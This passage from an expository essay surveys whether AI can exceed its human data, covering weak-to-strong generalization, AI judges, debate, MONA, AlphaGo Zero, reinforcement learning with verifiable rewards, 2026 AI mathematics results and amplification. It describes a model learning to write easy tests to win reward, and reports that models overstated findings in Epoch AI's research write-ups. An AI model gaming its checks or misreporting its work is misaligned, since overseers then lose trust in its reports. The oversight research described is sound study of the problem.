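Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much those clues help, using a small language model in place of the human judge. They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. They then trained a much larger model on the small one's answers, mistakes and all. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see what it could do with perfect teaching. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

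PGR = (student − weak teacher)/(best possible student − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the perfectly taught student 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only copied its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 standard language tasks, a student at the level of GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for trusting its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap, but they could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in ability. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like real human feedback, where they usually recovered only about 10%.

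Burns and colleagues suggest that the student can do this because it has already learned the task in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which task is meant. The teacher's mistakes seem hard to copy, and larger students copied fewer of them. With unlimited data and perfect training, though, a student would learn to reproduce every mistake. The researchers saw signs of this when the gap between teacher and student was large, with students improving at first and then getting worse as training continued.

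This helps explain how feedback from ordinary people can produce a model that outperforms them, but the extra ability comes from pretraining. The problem may be harder than the experiment suggests. A language model has read a great deal about how people think, so it might imitate human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes. The large models had also learned from text by people who could already do these tasks well. Knowledge that no human has written down might be harder to bring out.

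Later results are mixed. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the recovered share in image recognition fell steadily as the teacher got further behind the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also proves that a poor teacher and too much training both limit the student.

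*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes a 2026 project at Anthropic in which two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. They reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

However, the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see each one's score, which was based on the correct answers. Nobody would have such a score when supervising work that people can't judge. The models were also tiny. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they used the method badly, but so far the near-perfect figure has been obtained with only one pair of small models.

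### AI critics, debate and MONA

Developers can also try to improve the judge's assessments by giving her AI helpers that point out problems or test the work. The helper could be a second output of the network being judged, so that it can draw on whatever the network learns for doing the work. But the helper might not use that knowledge or report it honestly.

AI tools that help people judge work are improving. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an AI judge of whether another AI has completed a task on a computer. It agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, and it almost never approved a failure, while two earlier AI judges approved at least 22% and 45% of failures. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of successes, cutting wrongful approvals from 45% to 1% of failures would raise the share of approved attempts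 that were successful from 18% to 91%. Most of the improvement came from the judge's design, since giving the older judges the same underlying model helped only modestly. The researchers used human verdicts as their standard, so the result doesn't show that the AI judge can detect errors that people miss.

AI judges can also miss problems that people catch. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that human reviewers found invented or unsupported claims in AI-written papers that had already passed automated review. Often a model produces a good answer but the judge doesn't select it. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures this as the share of questions for which at least one of a model's attempts is right, minus the share for which the judge selects a right one. If at least one attempt is right for 90% of questions, and the judge selects a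 right one for 70%, a better judge could add up to 20 percentage points without any improvement in the model.

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. If an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check only one, picking at random gives her a 1% chance of finding the flaw. An opponent who knows where the flaw is can point to it, so she has to assess only that step. Wen, Zhong and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. They also warn that, apart from work on critiques, most research on helping judges hadn't tested its methods on the kind of subtle, misleading errors that feedback training produces.

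Debate depends on the opponent finding the flaw and the judge recognising it. If the false step relies on an idea the judge doesn't understand, she can only choose the more persuasive speaker. Debate also works less well when an answer rests on many small judgments, none of them clearly false.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, 2025), the training method that David Lindner described on the podcast AXRP, limits what the judge has to catch. Suppose a model writes the tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the test-writing step credit for the final result, so if easy tests raise the chance of passing from 60% to 95%, the model learns to write easy tests.

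MONA rewards the tests according to whether an overseer thinks they are a good basis for what comes next, and doesn't pass the later reward back to the step of writing them. The model therefore gains nothing by making the tests easy, unless the overseer mistakes easy tests for good ones. The overseer only has to judge whether this step looks sensible, not work out what trick the model might be preparing.

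Her foresight still limits the plan as a whole, but her foresight can improve. If a chess teacher who saw no point in the rook retreat watches some games in which it wins, she can approve of it from then on. The program's long-range play could then improve about as fast as she learns.

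## Whether practice on checkable tasks carries AI beyond its human data

A program that learns from results needs only a task that a machine can score, not a teacher who can tell in advance what will work. Go shows most clearly what such practice can add to human data, because DeepMind built champion Go programs both with and without human games.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo first learned by imitating human experts. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of expert moves in positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. A copy of the network then played against its own earlier versions, and training made moves from games it won more likely and moves from games it lost less likely.

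The practised copy beat the original imitator in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations before each move and the network didn't look ahead at all. The best earlier network trained only to imitate people won 11% of its games against Pachi.

The finished AlphaGo still used the network that imitated human players. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, and the search worked better when this network suggested which moves to examine than when the stronger network did. The researchers presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while practice had narrowed the stronger network to a single best one.

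AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it only the rules and started it from random play. In each position, it spent about 0.4 seconds on 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by its network. The share of simulations that went through each move gave a new set of move probabilities, usually much better than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

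(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) ln *p*(*a*),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *v* is the result the network predicted, *z* is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for move *a*, and π(*a*) is the search's. The second part is the log loss that an imitation learner minimises, except that the network copies its own search instead of a person.

Suppose a network gives the rook retreat in the earlier chess position a probability of 10%. The search explores where each move leads and ends up using 70% of its simulations on the retreat, so training moves the network's probability towards 70%. The next search starts from this better guess and can look further ahead.

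The researchers rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Used human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | Yes | 4,858 |
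| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

The 100–0 score exaggerates the effect of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 rating points. The researchers therefore ran a fairer comparison, training a network of the same design to predict human moves. This network predicted professionals' moves and the winners of their games better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The match against AlphaGo Master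 is also a fairly good comparison, since Master used the same basic design and method, with human data and hand-made features added.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to favor previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training, so it evidently did not learn Go in the order people do.

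Go suits this method unusually well. The rules let a program simulate any continuation perfectly, and searching through these continuations accounts for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength. Without search, its network rates 2,130 Elo points lower. Every game also has a winner, even when both players move at random, so the program can learn from its first game. In theorem proving, by contrast, a program that started by typing random symbols would almost never produce a proof to learn from.

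### How a language model practises

Language models get past this obstacle by starting from human text. Researchers call their training on checkable tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the common version that Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe, the model writes several solutions to the same problem and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each solution's advantage is then

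(its reward − the group's average reward)/(the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two solutions out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of eight. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that chance falls to 0.08%. The FetchMan robot that had seen only 5,000 demonstrations had a similar difficulty.

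The model's first successes therefore have to come from pretraining. This has led to a long dispute over whether practice gives a model new abilities or only helps it do reliably what it could already do sometimes.

### How 2% can look like a new skill

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

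With *p* at 2% and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Suppose training raises the model's success on its first attempt from 2% to 87%. Anyone who tests both versions once will think the model has learned to solve the problem, but the untrained model would have done as well with 100 attempts and somebody to pick out the right answer.

Researchers therefore give both versions many attempts. On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, suppose the untrained model has a 2% chance of solving each problem per attempt, while the trained model always solves 60 and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the untrained model about 2. With 46 attempts they are about level, and with 100 the untrained model solves about 87 while the trained model still solves 60. Practice has made the model much more useful but reduced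 the range of problems it can solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts, but the untrained ones overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

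The untrained models might have guessed some answers correctly, so the researchers read the working behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems. The untrained model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 it solved, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The researchers also found that the untrained models assigned high probability to the solutions the trained ones wrote, although they checked this on only two problems. When they trained a model on a stronger model's solutions, it solved more problems than its untrained version, however many attempts each was given. This suggests that a model can gain abilities from a stronger model's solutions that it doesn't gain from practice.

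Yue and colleagues concluded that the training methods of the time hadn't produced fundamentally new reasoning. They left open whether it would come from much more training, or from training in which a model acts over many steps and sees the results.

Even if the model before practice sets a limit, that limit need not be human level. A model trained on human text gives some probability to solutions that no person has written. Practice can make such a solution likely if the model occasionally produces it and a checker recognises it as correct. As in Rodriguez Dominguez's theory, the checker supplies information that wasn't in the text.

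The distinction between reliability and ability also becomes less clear when a task has many steps. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time. It completes the whole proof about once in 70,000 attempts, so 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 99%, it completes the proof 61% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

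### Evidence from longer and more careful training

The first prominent reply was that researchers had stopped training too early. According to the summary in Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged training can make a model solve some problems it couldn't solve before, even with extensive sampling. But in an ordinary language model, it is hard to know whether a strategy was absent before training or just rare.

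Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by building an artificial language with 20 symbols, in which they could check every step. One rule might let the model replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". They trained a small model on chains of these single steps. They then gave it long strings to reduce to one symbol, and rewarded it only if it ended with the right symbol.

Each answer had a length limit, and in the harder problems a solution written one step at a time was too long to fit. The model needed shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". Before reinforcement learning, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level and none of the 32 at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps, then discovered valid shortcuts and reused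 them.

The researchers also tried having the model imitate its own successful attempts. Results improved faster at first but soon levelled off. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and the model learns to repeat it. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so it makes an invalid step less likely if that step is more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

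The same thing happened with Qwen3-4B, a language model that the researchers trained to simplify logic circuits. At four levels where ordinary solutions were too long, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used one shortcut that training had never required, on seven of nine test circuits.

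This is good evidence that practice can assemble new procedures from familiar parts. But the hard problems were out of reach because of the length limit. With room for longer answers, the model might have solved many of them one step at a time even without the practice, so the new ability is mostly compression. The model also didn't develop the shortcuts reliably when its early training contained the same proportion of reducing steps but fewer of them in a row.

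Cai and colleagues tried to help models learn from problems they never solve. They gave five models 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones just inside and just outside each model's reach. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 of these, showed the model a teacher's worked solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics and similar tests, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models didn't improve through practice alone, but 60 worked solutions could hardly have contained the answers to the tests. More likely, the solutions taught the models enough of a method to start succeeding, and they then improved through practice.

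Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, suggest why the results disagree. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using data in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. The share of the *i*-th most common digit was proportional to *i* to the power −1.2. They then trained the network further with rewards for correct answers.

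When this practice concentrated on common digits, or covered all digits equally, the network got fewer images right within a given number of guesses. When it concentrated on rare digits, the number first rose and then fell, because the network forgot the common ones. The performance of networks that started with random weights did not decline in this way.

Language models seem to behave similarly. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's outputs after practice are often close to

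*f*(*x*; θ₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is its weights before practice, θ its weights afterwards, and ∇*f* how its output changes with a small change in each weight. In other words, practice mostly adjusts how the model uses features it already has. It quickly improves on easy problems and only slowly on hard ones, although the hard ones do most to extend what it can solve. In an unfamiliar subject the model has little to forget, so the gains show. In mathematics, where it is already good, forgetting can hide them.

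Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked inside a model with 1 billion parameters at 13 stages of practice on school arithmetic. Its success on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They trained simple detectors to tell from the model's internal activity whether a solution contained a planted mistake, and the detectors worked about equally well at every stage. The activity at the final answer did change. They conclude that practice leaves the model's thinking as it was and only makes it more likely to give its best answer first.

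The share of problems solved within 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, which they take as a sign that the knowledge was there all along. They tested 128 problems, so the rise amounts to three more problems solved. Their first measurement also came after 200 steps of practice. A small improvement by a small model on easy problems is weak evidence of what months of training do to a large one. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were hardly active early in practice and became important by the end.

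Together, these experiments make the strongest version of the "nothing new" view hard to defend. Practice often only makes a model more reliable, and sometimes narrower. But with enough training on problems at the limit of its ability, a model can learn procedures it almost never used before.

### The mathematics of 2026

All these experiments used small models and problems with known answers. In 2026, much larger models began solving problems whose answers nobody knew. In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. According to Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company said each result cost under $2,000 but didn't report how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

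The next release, on 6 October, did give a total. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups after giving a model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model solved or made some progress on roughly one problem in eleven. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. So OpenAI mostly did not run the model thousands of times on a problem and keep the one attempt that worked, though an agent can try and abandon many approaches within one run.

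The best-known result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for a family of optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the answers a standard method gives is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction unlike the codes researchers in the field had been using. She still thought there might be a more natural proof.

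Her remark bears on whether models only recombine what people wrote. The construction surely uses known mathematics, as human proofs do, but an expert who had spent years on the problem did not recognise it. The same release included a method for multiplying matrices that Aaronson describes as completely different from the one behind the previous record. It also settled a question about quantum computers that he had helped to pose in 2007. Most researchers had expected the opposite answer, so a model that only followed expert opinion would have tried to prove that instead.

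November's results were bigger still. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. ("Stochastic parrot" is a dismissive 2021 name for a language model, which Aaronson used as a joke.) The original hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. Three days later, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which means that no short recipe of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant of a matrix.

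OpenAI then proved that its October method for multiplying matrices is essentially the best possible. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he had never expected a proof of this kind to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field. Trying out candidates and keeping the ones that work can produce a good method, but it isn't enough to prove that no better one exists, because such a proof has to cover every method that anyone might ever think of.

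In December, djbinder checked how widespread such results were. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can sometimes be found just by searching.

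AI has gone beyond its human data on well-stated mathematical problems, since the proofs weren't in the data and people had looked for them for decades. This meets Cunningham's "super-strong" grade, because the best person on each of these questions had no answer. These results don't settle Byrnes's separate claim about whether a frozen imitator can keep learning.

### What the developers have published about training

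It is less clear how much of this came from practice. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to "an internal frontier model" but doesn't give the contribution of each kind of training. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes reinforcement learning in general terms and doesn't give this breakdown either.

An earlier OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it was a general reasoning model that drew on recent advances in reinforcement learning. It had no special training on olympiad problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists marked the proofs.

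A more direct observation comes from First Proof, a set of research problems in mathematics. James R. Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, describes trying the problems on a model while it was being trained to reason more rigorously. The model could already solve two and, by OpenAI's own estimate, solved at least three more as training continued. People sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy, and the account doesn't specify what the training rewarded. Still, the same model got better at research problems over a short period, presumably without reading much new human mathematics.

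These models have no equivalent of the AlphaGo Zero comparison, but the most plausible reading is that imitation and practice were both necessary. On this reading, the models learned mathematics from human text, which made their first successes possible, and practice made long chains of reasoning reliable enough to reach results that no text contained. The smaller experiments fit this account but can't confirm it for models of this size.

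### What a proof checker does for an overseer

Some of the October proofs, including the one for Unique Games, came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a program check that each step follows from the previous ones. Alpöge's proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read all of that, and Aaronson noted a day after the October release that humans seemed to have understood almost none of its proofs yet.

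An AI that defers to an overseer with a reliable checker can do far better work than the overseer could do or even understand. A few hours' thought would not be enough for Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's example, to work through a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But if he trusts the checker, he can approve the proof without following it. He only needs to confirm that the formal statement, which is much shorter than the proof, matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. The gain is limited to what the checker covers. Lean, for example, can establish that a theorem is true but not that it would be wise to act on it.

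### Costly experiments and easy pictures

AI research is one test of how far such ability extends, because researchers can measure whether a training method improves a model. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups also overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

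The result is checkable, but each check takes money and computing time. A model might test a few dozen ideas, while a mathematical agent can test thousands of steps. Anthropic's agents did much better at improving weak-to-strong training, where they worked with tiny models and could get as many attempts scored as they wanted. We would expect this difference if slow checks were the obstacle, but it doesn't prove that they were, because the two projects differ in other ways and the models Epoch tested were weaker than the one behind the October mathematics.

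Current systems also make mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 such questions. The Google researchers built them from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer each question and its close variants correctly on every attempt.

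If a model always failed the same 3% of questions, requiring consistency would leave its score at 97%. The drop means that many of the mistakes are on questions the model can also get right, either on another attempt or in a nearly identical version. Over many attempts, such a model can look capable if one success is enough, or unreliable if one failure counts against it. One success is enough for a mathematician with a proof checker, but an AI that runs a payroll needs to be right every month.

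Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. These questions have definite answers, so a developer could reward a model for getting them right. But more reasoning can't make up for a detail the model misread, and practice on mathematics doesn't train it to read images more accurately. A checkable task isn't enough if developers haven't trained the model on it, or if the model can't perceive the information the task depends on.

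### Slow and disputed results

Much important work can't be checked quickly. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second during its first three days of training, but a medical treatment, a school curriculum or a business strategy may take years to produce one noisy result. For example, a company testing whether a new sales policy wins 55% of contracts rather than the usual 50% needs to bid on about 400 before the difference is twice the typical variation due to chance. If it bids on one large contract a quarter, the test takes a century.

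Developers can look for faster substitutes, such as a simulation or an early sign of the eventual result. An AI health adviser could learn from changes in blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. But the model then learns to improve the substitute, so if some advice lowers blood pressure without preventing heart attacks, the model will learn to give it. Silver and Sutton's remedy, correcting the measure with people's later reports, is too slow here because it would also mean waiting for the heart attacks.

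Habits learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to other work. A model that has learned to look for its own mistakes in mathematics might do the same in a legal argument. But the habit may only produce longer arguments if the model gets no feedback on whether the mistakes it finds are real. The overstated write-ups in Epoch's test suggest that being good at work with a definite score does not make a model honest about work without one.

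In other cases, people disagree about what a good result is. No experiment can determine whether a poem is good or how a city should weigh cheaper housing against preserving its old buildings. A developer can reward a model for satisfying some group of judges, but then the model is learning from human feedback again.

Lean could check the mathematics in the Unique Games proof, which was right, but not the writing. Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without help from an AI, because its citations were often irrelevant and its key claims were scattered. These comments come from one expert's messages on the first evening, and OpenAI has promised to improve the writing and citations in future releases. But a human mathematician who could prove such a theorem would probably also have explained it better.

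Mathematicians had also chosen the conjectures that AI resolved in 2026, stating them precisely and judging them worth solving, in some cases more than a century earlier. A checker can confirm an answer to such a question, but there is no comparable test of whether a new question is worth asking. Moshkovitz imagines that mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help check those ideas and carry them out.

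## Whether human-level AI stays human-level when copied and sped up

Even if an AI is no better than a capable person at any single step of a job, a company could run thousands of copies of it day and night, each working faster than a person.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways a system could far exceed people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, he estimates, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Copying an AI and running it on faster chips can increase numbers and speed, but it is less clear that this can lead to better ideas.

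Michael Cohen, who later worked with Hutter on agents that consult a mentor, asked in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019) whether fast copies of ordinary people could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Developers would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them pictures, videos and sound recordings, and record what they typed in response. They would then train a model to imitate the group, freeze it, and run a great many copies at high speed. Cohen thought the plan seemed fairly safe.

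One commenter replied that developers might build a dangerous AI before they could build an accurate enough imitation of people. A system trained by reinforcement learning can ignore whatever doesn't help it reach its goal, whereas an imitator also has to reproduce people's biases, mistakes and stray memories. Cohen accepted that reinforcement learning needs far less data and intelligence than imitation does for chess, and somewhat less for driving. But he argued that an AI trying to take over the world would have to understand how people reason strategically, which is also the hard part of imitating them.

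Freezing the model also limits how much speeding it up can achieve. A person who works on a problem for ten years learns throughout. If Byrnes is right that a frozen imitator can't keep learning, one that does ten years of work in a day will have learned nothing by the end, apart from what is in any notes it kept.

### Amplification

Christiano's amplification scheme strengthens an AI's overseer by giving that person copies of the AI as helpers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version that relies on imitation. A person receives a question and can ask copies of the current model, *M*, smaller questions before answering, an arrangement called Amp(*M*). Developers then train *M* to produce the resulting answer by itself. Copies of the improved *M* help the person in the next round, and the cycle repeats.

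Suppose Hugh, the overseer from Christiano's essay, has to decide whether White should retreat the rook. He can't see a dozen moves ahead, but he can ask a different helper to judge the position after each likely reply. At first, the helpers judge these positions about as well as he would at a glance. Once the model has learned to match the group's answers, it can immediately judge a position as well as Hugh could by looking one move ahead. When copies of that model serve as the helpers in the next round, the group can in effect look two moves ahead.

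Christiano pointed out in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, by training its network to match the results of its own search. But AlphaGo Zero also learned from who won its games, whereas in amplification all the judgments ultimately come from people.

The amount of work behind each answer grows quickly. Suppose the first model matches one unaided person, and Hugh always uses five helpers. Together they do the work of 6 people. Once each helper can match that group, Hugh and his helpers do the work of 1 + 5 × 6 = 31 people, and in the next round 156. Six more rounds bring the total to about 2.4 million. With unlimited training, the model would approach what Christiano calls "Humans Consulting HCH" (HCH), a vast tree of people who consult one another.

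Christiano uses this to raise the limit on a deferring AI, which can do no better than the weaker of itself and its overseer. The overseer has helpers as good as the AI, so the AI and the overseer can improve together. In the version Hubinger analyses, the overseer is always at least as strong as any group the model has learned to imitate. He warns that the model could still become stronger than that group if it finds a more compact way of doing the same work.

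A tree of helpers can also accumulate mistakes. If an answer depends on 156 pieces of work and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, all of them are right only 21% of the time. Some of the helpers would therefore have to check the others' work.

Early experiments used problems that are easy to divide. In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei trained models on five small computing problems, such as finding where an item ends up after many identical shuffles. A simple program standing in for the human overseer split the question of where an item is after 64 shuffles into where it is after 32 and where an item in that place goes after 32 more. The models learned to solve the full problems without a separate source of correct answers. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise passages of a book and then summarise the summaries, so that people could judge each step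 without reading the whole book. The results matched the quality of human-written summaries for about 5% of books.

Hubinger notes that the scheme's usefulness depends on the assumption that people can always break a task they can't do into easier ones. If some important tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, amplification won't produce an AI that is good at them.

Yudkowsky first argues that perfectly imitating people would take a lot of resources, and he worries that imperfect imitation might be unsafe. Imperfect imitation matters more in amplification than in Cohen's plan, because each round of amplification trains on answers that the previous round's imperfect copies helped to write.

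Byrnes thinks such systems would matter about as much to the problem of superintelligence as internet search engines do, because they would be too weak to cause the problem or solve it. If a problem requires years of building new concepts, a helper given one fragment of it lacks the concepts to understand that fragment. The overseer could attach an explanation, but Byrnes's argument about textbooks would apply to that too.

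### Agent teams and formal proof

The AI teams that wrote formal proofs in 2026 provide newer evidence about dividing up difficult work. They test amplification only indirectly, because nobody trained a model to match a whole team's output and then repeated the process. The agents were also probably better than most people at parts of the job.

In August 2026, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the Prove2Me platform, the agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which holds all the statements in one tree, linked by proofs.

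The tree let an agent prove that a statement followed from two others before anyone had proved those two. Lean checked each link separately, so many agents could work at once. Anthropic's day-by-day account, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, records that the last open statement was proved at about ten o'clock on the eleventh evening, and the rest of the proof was completed within seconds.

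The only mathematics people wrote for the project was the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who led it, occasionally told the agents which theorems to finish first. But the agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument, so people had already supplied the main ideas. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

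A later experiment used 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or human steering. They shared their work through an ordinary database and used a third as many output tokens as the first team.

That is about nine times as fast as the original 11 days, but the second team had other advantages besides extra agents. It used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (smaller proved results) from the first project. It also had a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem. Choosing good milestones is much of the work of dividing a problem, so some of that work was already done.

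Axiom Math worked on a larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days.

People had a larger role here than in the Fermat projects. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and describe an initial blueprint they gave the agents. The blueprint drew on 139 papers and books and set 108 milestones, which the project divided into about 380 smaller tasks, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

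| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first proof | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million | Stated the goal and occasionally set priorities |
| Fermat, second proof | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About a seventh as many | Supplied milestones and earlier lemmas, then did not steer |
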